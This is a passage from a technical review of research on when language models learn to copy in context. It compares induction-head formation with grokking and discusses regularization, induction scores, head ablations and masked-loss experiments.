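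If copying develops like grokking, techniques that promote grokking should also help copying. Lv and colleagues tested this by training one set of models with 10% dropout on the attention weights and another with a weight decay of 0.1. With dropout, copying accuracy surged at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, but then fluctuated more. Both techniques raised the final accuracy, but Lv and colleagues do not report an earlier surge with weight decay.

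The analogy therefore led to a useful prediction, since regularization did help. But the pattern differs from the usual one in grokking, where weight decay has the best-documented effect on timing:

- Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most of the other techniques they tried.
- Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made grokking faster.
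- Nanda and colleagues also describe grokking as faster with more weight decay, although the epoch counts in their appendix run the other way. Their networks did not grok without regularization. Dropout could replace weight decay, but it seemed to take much longer.

Dropout changed when copying appeared, but weight decay apparently did not. The decay was probably strong enough to act in time. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a plausible value for a model of this size, a decay of 0.1 on its own would shrink a weight to about 37% of its initial value in 20,000 updates, well before the surge in copying.

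Testing one weight decay setting cannot rule out an effect on timing, because the right amount varies between tasks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained tiny networks on addition modulo 10, ten times at each setting. They grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1. Grokking does not strictly require weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step division experiment, and *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) produced grokking without it by training a network on the outputs of another that had already grokked.

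The higher final accuracy with weight decay may be linked to grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that, with enough data, a general solution needs smaller weights than a memorized one, so weight decay favours it. The paper extends this idea to earlier experiments in which in-context learning from induction heads faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Weight decay could likewise preserve the copying mechanism after it forms, which would raise final accuracy without making the surge happen earlier.

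The benefit of dropout is harder to interpret. Dropout is a general-purpose technique, and Lv and colleagues do not show whether it also speeds up abilities whose development does not resemble grokking. The shift from 15 to 10 billion tokens is also a single interval on their reporting scale. Varying the strength of weight decay would be a more specific test, since theories of grokking predict that the delay should shrink in a regular way as weight decay increases, until the decay becomes harmful.

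## Induction heads and what copying says about in-context learning

As a third argument for the comparison with grokking, Lv and colleagues report that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, form in shallow layers first and in deeper layers later. They see the same order in how a network's circuits develop during grokking.

### The induction score

Lv and colleagues gave each attention head an induction score between −1 and 1, the product of two measurements:

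*I* = *A* × *P*.

To measure *A*, Lv and colleagues feed the model 100 random tokens and then the same 100 again. At each token in the second half, an ideal induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. *A* is the average share of attention, from 0 to 1, that the head being tested gives to that position.

*P* measures what the head does with the token it attends to. Multiplying the head's weights by the model's input and output matrices gives a square matrix with a row and a column for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next token. If the eigenvalues of this matrix are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

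*P* = Σλᵢ / Σ|λᵢ|.

Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a particular combination of tokens without otherwise changing it. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination promotes it, which amounts to copying. A negative eigenvalue means the head suppresses the combination instead.

Suppose a head has eigenvalues 3, 1 and −0.5. They sum to 3.5 and their absolute values sum to 4.5, so *P* is 0.78. If the head also gives the right position 0.8 of its attention on average, its induction score is 0.62. A head that attends to the right token but makes it less likely has a negative score.

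A high score doesn't guarantee copying. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, so a positive *P* means that attending to a token raises that token's own score on average. But a head that raised all 32,000 scores equally would have a *P* of 1 without copying anything. The matrix also leaves out how other layers change a token's representation. The attention test is easier than the copying test because the right token is always 99 positions back, while copying can require the model to look back about 900 positions.

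### From shallow to deep layers

Lv and colleagues base the third argument on a plot of one model's scores. They set no threshold for when a head has formed and do not measure the strength of the trend.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, provides some independent support. Xu screened three public models with about a billion active parameters, at eight to ten checkpoints each, and counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right position at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline for the other positions. In each model, the late-forming head that Xu describes lies deeper than the strongest early ones:

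| Model | Layers of leading early heads | Layer of a head that strengthened later |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4 and 5 | 7 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 and 4 | 12 |
| OLMoE | 6 and 7 | 9 |

These are only examples, and Xu did not test for a trend across layers. OLMoE's final set of induction heads also includes one in layer 5, shallower than the two heads that led early.

For the grokking side of the comparison, Lv and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who trained an eight-layer transformer to chain two facts, such as who Barack's wife is and when she was born. Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the model did this:

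1. They ran the model on a normal question and recorded its internal states.
2. They replaced one input token so that the model gave a different answer, and recorded the states again.
3. They reran the original question with one internal state swapped for its altered version. The more often the swap changed the answer, the more that state mattered.

After grokking, the layers up to layer 5 looked up the first fact and identified Michelle, and layers 5 to 8 looked up the second. When the model had just fitted its training data, Michelle was already readable from its state at layer 5, but that state had very little influence on the answer until its influence grew greatly during grokking. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second step formed in the upper layers during grokking, and that the model had mostly memorized the chained facts whole before then.

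In both studies, something develops later in the deeper layers. In Wang and colleagues' model it was a second step that uses the result of the first, whereas in the copying model it was more heads of a type that the shallower layers already had. A shallow-to-deep order is also unsurprising in ordinary learning, because deeper layers work on the output of shallower ones. The order would be better evidence of grokking if skills that develop without a delay did not show it, but Lv and colleagues do not make this comparison.

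They also did not remove any heads to see whether copying depended on them. If disabling the deeper heads after the surge brought accuracy back down, that would show that the surge depended on them. Induction scores can't replace such a test, as Xu's removal experiments illustrate. Three early induction heads in Pythia later became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Removing them when they first formed cut accuracy on Xu's induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it. In OLMoE, one early head's induction score fell from 156 times the baseline to about 1, yet removing the head at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had switched to finding the current token's earlier occurrence, which also contributes to copying but is not measured by an induction score.

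### Why reliable copying comes so late

Lv and colleagues found that their model's in-context learning score levelled off at −0.5 nats after about 4,000 updates, or 1.85 billion tokens. Its use of context had therefore improved early, as in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Induction heads also formed early in Xu's models, by 3,000 updates (about 6 billion tokens) in Pythia and by 5,000 (10 billion) in OLMo. Copying accuracy in Lv's model surged much later, at about 28,600 updates.

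The early heads may be too weak. Xu's threshold of 50 times the baseline is fairly lenient. If the baseline is the average over all other positions in the 256-token input, a head at the threshold gives the right token only about 16% of its attention. But in Pythia, at least, the strongest induction head hardly strengthened after it formed. It gave the right token 172 times the baseline, or about 40% of its attention, at the 6-billion-token checkpoint, and 182 times the baseline at the end of training, after 300 billion tokens.

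A strong induction head does not guarantee accurate copying, either. In Xu's test, a random pair A B appears once among random filler tokens, and the model must predict B when A appears again. Even at the end of training, accuracy was only about 4–5%. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used an easier test on a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's training settings. The model was given a sequence of 25 random tokens, followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the last one. It was right 93.7% of the time after 5,000 updates, or about 10.5 billion tokens. It had 24 matching tokens to go on, while Xu's models had one. When a model appears to learn to copy therefore depends heavily on the test.

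Lv and colleagues' copying test gives the model 12 matching tokens, which should help, but the answer can be hundreds of tokens back, and several results suggest that distance makes copying harder. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) studied small Llama models trained on text from the same source, using a similar copying test. These models encode position in a way that makes attention depend on distance as well as content. Early in training, a few components of this encoding dominated attention and favoured the nearest tokens and the first ones. The models partly offset this bias as training continued. An induction head might therefore work on nearby text before it could find a match in the middle of a 900-token input. The evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues averaged over all heads and used inputs that repeated a single token.

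Godey and Artzi found that their ordinary, fully trained models became worse at predicting a repeated random sequence as the distance between the copies grew. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 nats expected from uniform guessing. Long-distance copying can evidently remain difficult for a model that is ten times the size of Lv and colleagues' model and was trained on more text.

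A longer input also contains more wrong places to copy from. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer transformer that sees a list of labelled items and must give the label of one of them. For a simplified version with three trainable quantities, they proved that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. Each extra labelled item adds both distance and a wrong candidate, so the proof doesn't separate the two effects. In real pretraining, however, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer. Longer stretches of ordinary text contain more repetitions to learn from, many of them close together, whereas the simplified task trains the model on one answer per input.

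Wrong matches would matter most if the copying test uses only the 16 characters in its printed example, since the model would then have to match several tokens at once to find the right place to copy from. Lv and colleagues' induction score can't show when that ability developed, because it uses random sequences drawn from the full vocabulary, where matching one token is nearly always enough.

Heads that form later may also make copying more reliable. In each of Xu's models, only about a third of the heads that passed the screen at either the formation of induction heads or the end of training passed it at both points. Removing OLMoE's late-joining heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at its first checkpoint and by 4.3 points at the end, so they had become more important. This would connect the third argument to the surge, because deeper heads could be the ones that turn occasional copying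 into reliable copying. But copying doesn't always improve as the set of heads changes. Removing some of Pythia's induction heads when they first formed lowered its score on Xu's test by 10.2 points, so it must have scored at least 10% at that point, and its final score was lower.

The obstacle may lie partly outside attention. Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer, which converts a model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, passes back too little of the training signal. In their small models, over 99% of the signal's magnitude was lost there. They also trained models on texts that each repeat a single symbol, which made it trivial to find what to copy. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary model still reached only 34% accuracy. The effect should be weaker with Lv and colleagues' vocabulary of 32,000, and Godey and Artzi did not study whether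 it delays copying.

Distance and wrong candidates are the explanations that best fit the evidence, because Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model could copy short random sequences accurately after only 5,000 updates. That model was about six times as large as Lv and colleagues', but Aoyama and colleagues found that size does not significantly affect when induction heads emerge. Lv and colleagues report accuracy averaged over near and distant sequences. Separate curves for each would show whether the model learned to copy over short distances first. Repeating the test with different numbers of distinct tokens would show how much the wrong candidates matter.

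### From copying to in-context learning

Lv and colleagues study copying for its role in in-context learning, but they acknowledge that in-context learning is more complex. They tested no in-context learning tasks because they lacked the computing resources to train models that could learn in context robustly.

Some of these tasks plainly involve copying, such as picking out the one word in a list that names an animal. In others, the answer is not in the input. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to supply "Cairo" from what it learned in training. Şahin and colleagues call the second kind abstractive, and they tested whether a model could learn such tasks with much less training in copying.

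Two 1-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one of them with the ordinary loss. For the other, the loss excluded any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. An induction head could have predicted these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the total. They stayed in the model's input, but predicting them gave no training signal.

By the end of training, the masked model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A control experiment showed that the choice of masked tokens caused the difference. At 5,000 updates, the masked model scored 13.3%, while a model with the same number of tokens masked at random scored 93.5%, almost the same as the ordinary model. Only one of the masked model's 128 heads ever gave more than 80% of its attention to the right position, compared with 12 in the ordinary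 model.

Even so, the masked model learned abstractive tasks, and at about the same time as the ordinary one. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 of them with five worked examples per prompt. In a second version, they chose examples that never had the same answer as the test question, so that the model could not copy it:

| Tasks | Ordinary model, usual prompts | Masked model, usual prompts | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Masked model, answer excluded |
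|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Knowledge (11 tasks) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8 tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3 tasks) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves, because Şahin and colleagues changed the training and observed the effect. It shows that these abilities do not need the usual abrupt formation of induction heads. They may still need some copying, since the masked model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random repetition. The masked model's advantage when the answer was excluded may also have another cause. The loss was averaged over the remaining tokens, so each token that the model could not copy counted about 1.5 times as much as in ordinary training.

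In the sentence-level results, copying helps when a task has only a few possible answers, because the right one often appears in the examples. The ordinary model did far better than the masked model on the usual prompts for these tasks. Copying a label from the examples is a legitimate way to do them. Prompts that exclude the answer instead test whether the model can produce a label that isn't in the prompt.

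The same experiment helps show what the in-context learning score measures. The score improved suddenly in the ordinary model but seemed to worsen during training in the masked one. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only on tokens that induction could not predict, the ordinary model no longer improved suddenly, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The early plateau in Lv and colleagues' model is therefore reasonable evidence about copying on ordinary text but poor evidence about in-context learning more broadly.

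Copying also takes more than one form. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which carry the meaning of a whole word. They identified these heads by transplanting each head's output from a prompt with a repeated passage into one without it. A token head made the next token of the passage more likely. A concept head also raised the probability of the token after that, which suggests it had passed on the whole word.

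Feucht and colleagues then disabled each type of head by replacing its output with an average. In Llama-2-7b, disabling token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate and produce synonyms and antonyms. Disabling concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either type of head was enough. Without 32 of its token heads, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token heads in Pythia were less clear.

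Lv and colleagues' test uses random tokens, so it mainly measures the token route. The late surge may therefore be weak evidence of when a model learns to carry over meaning. The two kinds of copying could still have a common origin, because some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2 had copied single tokens earlier in training. But Şahin and colleagues found that concept heads also developed in their masked model, so strong token copying does not seem to be a necessary first stage.

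The number of induction heads is not a reliable guide to copying ability, either. On a short test, Godey and Artzi's models with a built-in copying component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied better because the new component had taken over much of the copying. These models also did better on few-shot tasks with long inputs, where the average score with full attention rose from 20.7 to 28.3. But they were also more accurate at predicting tokens they did not copy, and most of the overall benefit vanished when Godey and Artzi blocked the component's training signal to the rest of the network. The few-shot gain may therefore come largely from better training rather than from copying.

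The link to retrieval is more direct. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. In models whose attention reached back only 256 tokens per layer, adding the copying component raised the success rate from 14.3% to 99.4%. With full attention, which already covers the whole text, the component raised it only from 49.7% to 54.8%.
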